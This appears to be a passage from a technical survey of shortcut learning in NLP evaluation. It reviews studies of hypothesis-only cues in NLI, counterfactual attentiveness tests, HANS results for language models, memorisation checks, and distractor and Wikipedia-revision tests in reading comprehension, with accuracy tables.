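Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected SNLI test pairs that either a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since those were the most likely to contain cues. They then wrote new premises by hand so that the same hypotheses needed different labels. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, in which a girl walks an ox in a green field. In the new premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed.

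They edited 50 pairs for each of the six possible label changes and tested RoBERTa-base, which they had trained on ordinary SNLI:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy on edited pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |

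Another 300 examples came from a related task, in which a model decides whether a new fact makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely. For example, a man sitting in a dim restaurant may be eating, but learning that he is browsing a menu makes this less likely. The new fact alone was enough for 65% accuracy. Srikanth and Rudinger kept the new fact fixed and edited the hypothesis to reverse the answer. RoBERTa got 75% of these examples right in one direction and 76% in the other.

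A model that ignored the edited text would have failed on nearly all the pairs whose label the cues had given away. RoBERTa clearly used the context, but it averaged 73% on the edited SNLI pairs, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Some of that difference may come from debatable labels, because the second author labelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended answers and agreed with them only about 85% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.78). The accuracies are the best from five training runs.

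The 42% is harder to explain away. RoBERTa mostly kept answering "neutral" on those pairs, yet it got 90% of the entailments with edited premises right when the original label was contradiction, so such entailments were not difficult in general. The two groups share the same right answer but have different kinds of hypothesis. RoBERTa may have treated the purposes, causes and descriptive details that workers added to neutral hypotheses as a sign of neutrality, even when the new premise confirmed them. Alternatively, these additions, which often concern people's intentions, may take subtler reasoning to confirm than a desert does.

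### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

Writing premises by hand limits how many examples researchers can test. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, proposed an automatic method, the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT). For NLI it works as follows:

1. Give the model ordinary pairs from the development set and record its predictions.
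2. Keep only the pairs that it labels entailment or contradiction.
3. Replace each premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The hypothesis now has nothing to do with the premise, so the label should be neutral.
4. Run the model again and count how often its prediction changes. Repeat this with five random premises per hypothesis and average the results.

"The other men were shuffled around" follows from "The other men shuffled", for instance, but not from "The dog barked". A model that still answers "entailment" with the second premise probably makes little use of the premise. Step 2 is needed because a pair that the model already labels neutral should stay neutral.

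The method depends on random pairs being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 random pairs from each dataset by hand, and in all 50 from MNLI the model's original label was no longer correct. In SNLI, neutral was the correct label for only 70% of the pairs, so they left that dataset out. Its captions are so alike that a premise about a man at a chalkboard can be paired with a hypothesis about a person hiking. SNLI's annotators assumed that both sentences were about the same person if possible, which makes this pair a contradiction.

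They used the same procedure for paraphrases and reading comprehension. For reading comprehension, they replaced the passage and expected the model to find no answer. The table shows the results, in percent, for up to 12 fine-tuned models per dataset. WANLI is an NLI dataset that crowdworkers and a language model produced together, and NewsQA consists of questions about news articles.

| Dataset | Most common label | Best partial-input baseline | Predictions that changed |
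|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |
| WANLI | 48.3 | 55.7 | 97.8–99.8 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 63.2 | 97.0–100 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 78.8 | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS | 55.8 | 58.6 | 78.7–100 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 33.4 | 98.5 | 97.6–99.5 |
| NewsQA | 28.8 | 96.8 | 98.9–99.7 |

MNLI has strong hypothesis cues, and models trained on it often kept their answers when the premise changed. But models trained on datasets with strong cues did not always ignore the rest of the input. On QQP, one question alone was enough for 78.8% accuracy, yet models given both questions almost always changed their answers when one question changed. The reading comprehension datasets are a weaker example, because the question-only baseline inserted the correct answer into a random passage, so a model could score well by finding the phrase that fit the question.

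Larger models did worse than smaller ones on MNLI in five of the six model families. For example, the share of changed predictions was 78.8% for DeBERTa-base but 68.6% for DeBERTa-large. On HANS, larger models usually relied less on word overlap, so an improvement on one shortcut does not necessarily extend to another.

GPT-3 did not need fine-tuning, since it could learn the task from a few solved examples in its prompt. More examples made it more accurate on MNLI but less attentive:

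| Solved examples in the prompt | MNLI accuracy (%) | Predictions that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| 6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| 9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MNLI examples during pretraining. The selection in step 2 might also matter. If GPT-3 answered "neutral" to most pairs without examples, it would have switched to "neutral" easily after a change of premise, and its high score would partly reflect this tendency. Not every model showed this pattern. Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on many tasks with instructions, changed almost 99% of its predictions with or without examples.

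Language models can also ignore a premise for reasons unrelated to annotation. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that, even with random premises, models predicted entailment more often when they judged the hypothesis to be true based on their training text. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this effect to that of hypothesis-only cues but attributes it to pretraining. A low CAT score does not show whether the cause is annotation or pretraining.

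### Problems with random premises

A model can detect that a premise is irrelevant and still get a low CAT score. For example, a model that labels every unrelated pair a contradiction will change all of its "entailment" answers and none of its "contradiction" answers, so it will score about 50% if the two are equally common. Elazar and colleagues do not report results separately for the two labels, so their results don't show how much of MNLI's low score comes from this.

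Random pairs also differ from the pairs in most training sets. MNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis for its premise, so MNLI rarely pairs sentences on unrelated subjects. The PAWS results suggest that this difference matters. Partial-input baselines on PAWS barely beat the most common label, so a model can exploit little in one sentence alone, but RoBERTa-large kept its answer for 21% of the swapped pairs. Nearly all PAWS pairs share most of their words, so RoBERTa-large may not have learned how to classify two sentences that share none.

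Elazar and colleagues also trained on swapped premises, adding a copy of each entailed or contradictory MNLI pair with a random premise and the label neutral. T5-large then changed 99.7% of its predictions, up from 71.5%, and its MNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%. By the reasoning of inoculation by fine-tuning, the original failure came from a gap in the training data. But T5-large could have passed by learning to detect when the premise and hypothesis are about different subjects, while still using the same hypothesis cues when they are related.

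A high CAT score has limits too. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on word overlap would do well on CAT, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. It would still fail HANS. CAT also leaves out every pair that the model first labels neutral, where Srikanth and Rudinger found the clearest sign of reliance.

### Removing the information from the premise

Ignatev and colleagues were developing an NLI method that turns premises into pictures, and wanted to know how much it and ordinary models depended on the hypothesis. They replaced every premise with "Something is happening" and scored the models' answers against the original labels, even though those labels no longer follow from the premise. A model that still gets many answers right must be getting them from the hypothesis.

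Their fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 51.4% on the easy hypotheses and 28.1% on the hard ones, a difference of 23.3 points. Random guessing would score 33.3% on both. The two picture-based methods had smaller differences, of 8.5 and 12.2 points.

The score below chance is weaker evidence than it appears. The correct answer to almost all of these altered pairs is "neutral", but a model that always gave that answer would be marked right only on the pairs originally labeled neutral. Ignatev and colleagues' accuracies for each label imply that 88 of the 276 easy pairs and 70 of the 285 hard ones had that label. A model that ignored the hypothesis and always answered "neutral" would therefore score 31.9% on the easy pairs and 24.6% on the hard ones, both also below chance.

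The 51.4% is much more informative. No single label makes up more than about 34% of the easy pairs, so RoBERTa must have been choosing labels according to the hypothesis. Ignatev and colleagues noticed that the model seemed to respond to modifiers, among other features, consistent with the cues for neutrality in SNLI.

### How one model could produce all three results

The same model can follow an informative premise and fall back on hypothesis cues when the premise is no help. Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine evidence, shows why:

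P(label | premise, hypothesis) ∝ P(label | hypothesis) × P(premise | label, hypothesis)

The first factor is the probability of each label given the hypothesis alone, which a hypothesis-only baseline estimates. The second is how likely the premise is under each label. Suppose a hypothesis contains *sleeping*, and this cue alone makes the probability 0.8 for contradiction and 0.1 for each other label. If an edited premise is 50 times as likely under entailment as under either other label, the relative weights are 0.1 × 50 = 5 for entailment, 0.8 for contradiction and 0.1 for neutral. The probability of entailment is then 5/5.9, or about 85%, and the model answers correctly. If the premise is equally likely under every label, the probabilities don't change, and the model answers "contradiction".

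Srikanth and Rudinger wrote premises that strongly support a new label, so such a model would do well on their test. The premise "Something is happening" provides almost no evidence, and neither does a premise on another subject, unless the model has learned that a change of subject means neutral. The same model would therefore appear to use the premise in the first test and ignore it in the other two. No one has shown that RoBERTa works this way, but Srikanth and Rudinger's 42% also fits this explanation if the cue for neutrality was sometimes strong enough to outweigh the new premise.

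The studies also differ in how the models were trained. Srikanth and Rudinger trained on SNLI for two epochs, whereas Elazar and colleagues' low scores come from MNLI models trained for ten. Running all three tests on the same models would show how much of the disagreement is due to the edits.

If the account is right, the edited-premise test is the best of the three for predicting how models do on ordinary SNLI and MNLI pairs, because workers wrote those hypotheses for premises that usually determine the label. The cues would then affect the model's answer mainly in close cases. This would be consistent with RoBERTa's accuracy on hard pairs, which was 83.1% with their real premises and only 28.1% without them. The other two tests more closely resemble other uses, such as checking whether a document supports a claim that it never mentions. A model that falls back on the wording of the claim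 could make many more errors on that task than one would expect from its benchmark score.

### A weak baseline does not show that a dataset is clean

Researchers have also drawn the opposite inference, that a dataset on which partial-input baselines fail has no artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a counterexample by adding one code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of code words determines the label:

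| Code word in the premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither sentence's code word helps predict the label by itself. A model that sees both sentences can get every label right by memorising the nine combinations of code words, without understanding English.

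They then looked for cues of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples the first model got wrong. For example, the hypothesis-only model answered "entailment" for "The young boy is crying", but when also given the noun *camera*, BERT correctly answered "contradiction", probably because children near cameras in the training captions tend to be smiling.

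Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person, though *camera* is arguably real, if weak, evidence about whether a child is crying. The "hard" subset of SNLI therefore contains examples that a model can solve with very little of the premise, and a good score on it does not prove that the model used the whole premise. Word overlap is another cue that needs both sentences, and it too may be more useful on the hard subset. Ignatev and colleagues ranked each premise's hypotheses by how many word sequences they shared with it. This crude method classified 44.6% of the hard pairs correctly, compared with 39.1% of the easy ones.

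## Large language models on altered MNLI and newly written items

Most of the models in the hypothesis-only studies learned NLI by training on SNLI or MNLI. Large language models usually follow an instruction instead, and their pretraining data may include MNLI. If such a model still labels an MNLI pair correctly after researchers delete the words a reader would need, it may be using a cue in the remaining text, or it may have memorized the example.

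In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to distinguish between these explanations. They tested eight language models on altered versions of MNLI and a harder dataset, ANLI, and then on 368 new items that none of the models could have seen.

### Removing words from MNLI and ANLI

*NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and argues that if accuracy stays high on corrupted text, statistical patterns in the dataset are probably guiding the predictions. For example, removing the nouns from "Two dogs are running through a field" leaves "Two are running through a". A reader can no longer tell what is running, but *no* or *never* in the hypothesis would still hint at a contradiction.

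ANLI (Adversarial NLI) should offer fewer such hints. Annotators received a premise and a target label and tried to write a hypothesis that a model would get wrong. When they succeeded, other people checked the label. There were three rounds, each against stronger models trained on examples from the round before. A simple hypothesis-only classifier scores 54.3% on MNLI but only 42% to 43% on ANLI. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that the third round was still difficult, with none of six Llama and Mistral models exceeding 70%.

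To compare models with different starting accuracies, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated retained performance, R, the percentage of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives the change:

R = 100 × (s_altered − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean and s_altered are the accuracies on the original and altered text, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI scored 87.8% on the original pairs, which is 54.5 points above chance. On the text without nouns, its R was 72, so it kept about 39 of those points and scored about 72.6%.

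### Correcting for answer bias

Altering the text can also make a language model favour one answer. When the nouns were removed from MNLI pairs, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% of them, up from 63% with the nouns left in. This shift would lower its accuracy even if it could still tell the pairs apart to some extent.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore averaged the model's scores for each label over all the items, subtracted that average from the label's score on each item, and took the label with the highest result. Suppose a model's average scores are 0.2 for entailment, 0.6 for neutral and 0.2 for contradiction, and on one pair it gives them 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35. Its raw answer is "neutral", but only contradiction scores above its average, so the corrected answer is "contradiction".

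The correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI without nouns from 22, based on its raw answers, to 49. The corrected figure better measures how much information the model still uses, but the raw figure is closer to what a user would experience, since someone who asks a single question has no set of items to average over.

The table gives accuracy on the original text and R without nouns. The R values are corrected for all models except RoBERTa, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

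| System | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI R | ANLI accuracy (%) | ANLI R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
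| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly retained 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference, since the two OLMo models were almost level on MNLI. Shuffling the words had a similar effect on the four models with public weights (Qwen, Muse Glimmer and the two OLMo models), which retained 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 18% on ANLI.

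Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Reasoning may not be the cause, because Grok's scores come from 400 items per task and were not corrected for answer bias. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the correction recovered about 6 points of accuracy on MNLI and less than 2 on ANLI's first round, so omitting it can make the difference between the two datasets look smaller. Mistral Large 3, whose scores are also uncorrected, has the next smallest difference.

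ANLI may be more fragile both because it lacks hypothesis cues and because its questions depend more on specific facts. When the researchers removed numerals, the public-weight models retained 96% to 98% of their original performance on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. When they removed the whole premise but left the hypothesis intact, GPT-4o retained more on ANLI (37%) than on MNLI (26%). The premises in ANLI's first two rounds come largely from Wikipedia, so GPT-4o may have classified some hypotheses using information about their subjects from its training data.

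Knowledge helps on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions on which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a similar test. They measured how well each model's scores separated the two answers on 1,519 yes/no questions. A simple classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always guessing the most common answer, but the language models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without evidence passages. High retention is therefore not enough to show that a model uses annotation artifacts.

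### Memorisation as a rival explanation

The available evidence about pretraining data suggests that memorisation does not explain why models do better on MNLI's altered pairs, even though MNLI is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection that closely resembles OLMo 3's pretraining data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found 21% of MNLI's premises, compared with 72% and 71% in ANLI's first two rounds. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared. If having seen the source text made models robust, they should have coped better with the removal of nouns in ANLI than in MNLI.

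They also compared examples whose premises appeared in the collection with examples whose premises did not. Of 80 comparisons, 7 had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and about 4 would be expected by chance. The 7 differences went in both directions. In a further test, Qwen3.8-27B had to restore a hidden word that occurred nowhere else in the pair. It succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MNLI.

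Madaan and colleagues reached a compatible result for unaltered text. They trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from scratch and compared accuracy on each full test set with accuracy on the examples that shared no long word sequences with the training data. Contamination barely raised the scores on MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

These searches miss paraphrased copies, and only the companies that built GPT-4o and Grok can search those models' training data. RoBERTa's results support an argument that does not depend on searches. RoBERTa retained more on MNLI than any of the language models, and it learned the task from MNLI's training pairs, not the test pairs.

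### New items in two styles

For a direct test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia articles and news summaries written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote a hypothesis for each label in two styles. For the MNLI style, the models received the instructions given to MNLI's crowdworkers, along with some MNLI training pairs as examples. For the cue-free style, the instructions prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only pairs for which every label matched the intended one and nobody reported a problem.

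This left 168 MNLI-style items and 148 cue-free ones. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and none of the cue-free ones.

Another 52 pairs match a sentence from the first version of a new Wikipedia article with its counterpart in the current version. These are the closest of the new items to naturally occurring text because nobody wrote the sentences to fit a label, but the comparison between the two styles excludes them.

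The advantage persisted on text that no model had seen, which is evidence against memory as the explanation for the results on MNLI. Without nouns, all eight language models retained more on MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on cue-free items (37% to 57%). The order reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, a change that removes negation and other function words. The seven models tested this way retained 42% to 59% on MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on cue-free items.

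The reversal is better evidence of cue use than the noun result alone. If MNLI-style items were simply easier, they should have stayed easier after either change. But the cue-free hypotheses are longer, so the reversal could also occur because they keep more useful content when only nouns and verbs are left.

On the intact new items, the models scored 98% to 100% in the MNLI style and 93% to 98% in the cue-free style, so they evidently did not need the cues to make these inferences. This fits the earlier suggestion that models rely on hypothesis cues mainly when the premise doesn't help.

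### A cue effect that did not carry over to MNLI

The new items also allow a comparison of controlled and natural examples within the same models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used their hypothesis-only classifier to split both MNLI and the MNLI-style items into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If a model uses the same cues as the classifier, it should lose less accuracy on the easy items than on the hard ones when the nouns are removed.

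The table shows how many more points the models lost on hard items than on easy ones. A negative number means they lost more on the easy items.

| Model | New MNLI-style items | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 10.9 (uncertain) | 7.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 17.8 | 4.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 18.5 | No reliable difference |
| GPT-4o | 17.1 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.6 | No reliable difference |
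| Mistral Large 3 | 28.1 | No reliable difference |
| Grok 4.7 | 22.7 | No reliable difference |

For Qwen and the OLMo models, the effect on the new items correctly predicted the direction of the effect on MNLI but overestimated its size. The four hosted models, which researchers can access only through a provider, showed effects of 17 to 28 points on the new items but no consistent effect on MNLI, where GPT-4o's difference went in the opposite direction. Among the other changes to the text, only removing the premise produced a reliable effect for any hosted model (7.9 points, for DeepSeek). Overall, the results on the new items were a poor basis for predicting those on MNLI, although the new items imitate MNLI's style.

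The true effects could easily be 10 points larger or smaller than estimated, because the classifier's score implies about 110 easy and 58 hard MNLI-style items. The MNLI comparison used 2,000 pairs for most of the hosted models, which should be enough to detect a 17-point effect, but only 400 for Grok.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest two possible causes but establish neither. The hosted models may have memorised parts of MNLI, which would help them on both hard and easy pairs, or they may rely on cues that the classifier cannot detect, such as word overlap.

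Stronger cues in the new items could also contribute. The classifier does 11 points better on them than on MNLI, although it learned its cues from MNLI. Proebsting and Poliak found that the cues in model-written hypotheses are concentrated in very few words. A simple classifier with only ten words as features scored above 60% on each of their model-written datasets, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

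The measure may hide an effect on MNLI, because a model cannot lose accuracy on items it already gets wrong. Suppose GPT-4o gets 90% of easy pairs and 71% of hard pairs right on the original text, but only 65% of easy and 54% of hard pairs without nouns. These invented figures roughly match its overall scores. It would lose 25 points on the easy pairs and only 17 on the hard ones, but without nouns it would still be 11 points more accurate on the easy pairs. The measure could hardly hide an effect this way on the new items, because the models start close to 100% on both kinds.

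Starting scores are lower on MNLI partly because many of its labels are debatable. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had apparently got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. The new items are unusually clear because the researchers discarded those whose labels did not match.

These items are not perfectly reliable, however. Most have only one label, given by a volunteer. None of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and half of the judgements took 21 seconds or less. Before filtering, the volunteers' labels matched the intended ones 85.6% of the time. A larger set of pairs written by people, with several labels per pair, would show whether the mismatch with MNLI comes from the models or from the items.

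### Language models on HANS

Language models' results on HANS can also depend on the prompt, which makes prediction harder. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, introduced Shortcut Suite, which includes 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, several altered versions of those pairs, and 3,000 HANS items for each of the three rules. They tested models from 2023 and early 2024 both with no solved examples in the prompt and with three random ones from MNLI. The table gives MNLI accuracy in percent and the HANS reliance gap in points, averaged over the three rules.

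| Model | MNLI, no examples | HANS gap, no examples | MNLI, three examples | HANS gap, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 12 | 83.9 | 6 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 18 | 77.9 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 4 | 61.7 | 70 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 26 | 57.8 | 97 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | −28 | 63.9 | 13 |

Adding three MNLI examples to the prompt did not change LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on MNLI, but it made the model answer "entailment" to almost every HANS item. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed nearly as much. Rajaee and colleagues had seen a similar shift in BERT after training it on a few dozen labelled pairs. For the two prompted models, a HANS score depends on the prompt as well as the model, so it may not apply when the same model is used differently.

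GPT-4 did much better than the other models. Without examples, it got all the inconsistent overlap items right, but only 73.5% of the subsequence items and 80.0% of the constituent items. Asking it to reason step by step raised the constituent score to 94.0% but lowered the subsequence score to 61.3%.

GPT-4 looked far less robust on altered MNLI pairs. Its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses. Like the earlier negation stress test, this result is weak evidence about how models behave on natural pairs, since a model might answer "neutral" just because the premise mentions no colours.

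In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS with the same yes/no prompt. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised accuracy to 87% on HANS but lowered it to 75% on MNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, so GPT-4o answered "no" more often on both datasets. This looked like an improvement on HANS, where the usual error is a false "yes", but the HANS result was a poor guide to how the graphs affected accuracy on natural pairs.

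Fine-tuning can still produce the pattern that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained two models on a small part of MNLI:

| Model | Training | MNLI, same genres (%) | HANS, consistent (%) | HANS, inconsistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
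| LLaMA 3.1 8B | With guidance | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | With guidance | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

The second method rewards the model for giving the right label after a description of how to do the task properly, and penalises it for giving that label after a description of a misleading rule. Neither description appears at test time. The method modestly reduced errors on HANS and left performance on MNLI almost unchanged, much like the earlier repairs to BERT.

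Very small models may not do the task well enough for a HANS score to reveal a shortcut. For instance, Gemma 3 1B's HANS score of 52.3% was close to guessing in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

Like the comparisons of BERT runs, these studies report MNLI accuracy only for the whole dataset, so they cannot show whether a language model that fails on HANS also fails on natural exceptions to the overlap rule.

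For reasoning models, the closest evidence comes from a different test of grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) measures how well models understand sentences with clauses nested inside one another, some plausible and some not. A model that guesses from plausibility should do worse on the implausible ones. When Claude reasoned first, its accuracy on hard questions about sentences at the sixth level of complexity rose from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. On easy questions, reasoning helped Claude far more with implausible sentences, which suggests that it relied less on plausibility when it reasoned. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences, so reasoning did not reduce the advantage of plausible content for them.

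## Reading comprehension: synthetic edits and real Wikipedia revisions

In NLI, researchers who want many exceptions to a shortcut usually have to write them. In reading comprehension, many passages come from Wikipedia, which keeps every version of a page as editors revise it for reasons unrelated to research. Researchers can therefore test models on these revisions as well as on edits meant to fool them, and compare the results.

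### Distracting sentences

The best-known synthetic edits come from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They altered SQuAD 1.1, a set of 107,785 questions whose answers a model can copy from a Wikipedia paragraph. They suspected that models could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words, much the same shortcut that ALSQA tests. To find out, they added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

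1. A program changes the meaning of the question by swapping in antonyms and similar names or numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
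4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the real answer.

This leaves up to five versions of the sentence. AddSent tries them all on a model and counts only the model's worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks a version at random.

Jia and Liang scored answers with F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Across sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent and to 46.6 with AddOneSent. In the four models they examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were phrases from the added sentence. Crowdworkers' F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with AddOneSent, so the added sentences rarely misled people.

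Still, a real paragraph about ABC is unlikely to mention an NBC division of Central Park. Training one model, BiDAF, on such sentences also helped only narrowly. Its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers.

The scores are also out of date. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complains that researchers kept citing them as evidence about current systems. The model with the best ordinary SQuAD score in the original study got 39 on AddSent, while BERT-base got 64 and XLNet-base, from 2019, got 69.

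Distractors can still mislead newer models, especially when written for that purpose. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to questions from 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with a random document and by 38.3% with misleading text that a language model had written for each question. On MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, its score fell from 87.3 to 85.0 with random documents and to 37.4 with the misleading text. A test with purpose-written distractors would have poorly predicted how stray text affects this model. Distractors can also hurt smaller models. *EXCISE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 64.7% on medical exam questions, but 37.4% and 32.7% when two kinds of distracting sentence were added.

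### Replacing a passage with another revision

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested models on real Wikipedia edits. They compared each revision of the articles behind each test set with the previous one and collected the paragraphs that had changed. When the earlier version of a paragraph matched a test passage, they replaced the passage with the later version and left the question unchanged. They kept a new passage only if it had at least one question whose accepted answers all still appeared in the text.

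Most of the edits rephrase text or add facts, though a few are vandalism. The passages are real Wikipedia text, but crowdworkers wrote the SQuAD questions for research, so this test is only partly natural.

The study covers nine datasets and 42 models. On SQuAD, the edits made little difference to sixteen encoder models, the family that includes BERT and RoBERTa. Their F1 fell by 0.2% to 1.0% of its original value on SQuAD 1.1, and by 0.4% to 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. The largest drop on either type of question was 3.06%, for a version of ALBERT on SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions. Ten of the sixteen models did slightly better on the unanswerable questions after the edits, which may have made them slightly more likely to predict that a question has no answer.

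Wu and colleagues found 384 questions in SQuAD 2.0 that at least one encoder model got right before the edit and wrong after it. They compared these with 384 questions that every model got right both times. Similar kinds of edits occurred in both groups, and longer edits did no more harm than shorter ones. The location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes.

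Some of the harmful edits resemble AddSent because Wikipedia's editors accidentally introduced a distractor. One SQuAD paragraph lists graduates of the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a former CEO of Goldman Sachs. Another revision has a longer list, with two former chief operating officers of Goldman Sachs. When asked for the Goldman Sachs CEO, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B answered "Jon Corzine" with the first version and named one of the operating officers with the second. The small drops on SQuAD as a whole suggest that such distractors are rare or that models usually answer correctly despite them.

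### How selecting for failure inflates a drop

Wu and colleagues then built two "challenge" sets, with 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. They kept only questions on which the edit caused at least one encoder model to fail. They tried each pair of passages in both directions and treated whichever version led to more failures as the edited one.

On these sets, the scores of Flan-T5 models and large language models fell by roughly 4% to 28%. GPT-4o's scores fell by 7.8% (17 questions) and 6.2% (22 questions). Several of the models also have results on the full tests, which show how much the selection matters. The table gives changes as percentages of each model's original score.

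| Model | SQuAD 1.1, full | SQuAD 1.1, selected | SQuAD 2.0, full | SQuAD 2.0, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | −0.8 | −11.1 | −1.1 | −11.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | −1.0 | −11.1 | −1.4 | −12.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9 | −8.6 | −0.9 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4 | −15.6 | +0.4 | −9.6 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4 | −13.2 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Falcon 7B | −0.9 | −6.4 | −5.4 | −28.3 |

To see why selection has this effect, suppose a model gets 4,500 of 5,000 questions right. The edits turn 100 of its right answers into wrong ones and 60 of its wrong answers into right ones, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.2%. If researchers keep only the 100 questions with new errors, discarding the 60 edits that helped and the 4,840 that made no difference, its accuracy on that set falls from 100% to 0%. The result would be the same if all 100 errors were random. As Bowman points out, researchers can build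 a test on which a model scores zero as long as it makes any errors at all.

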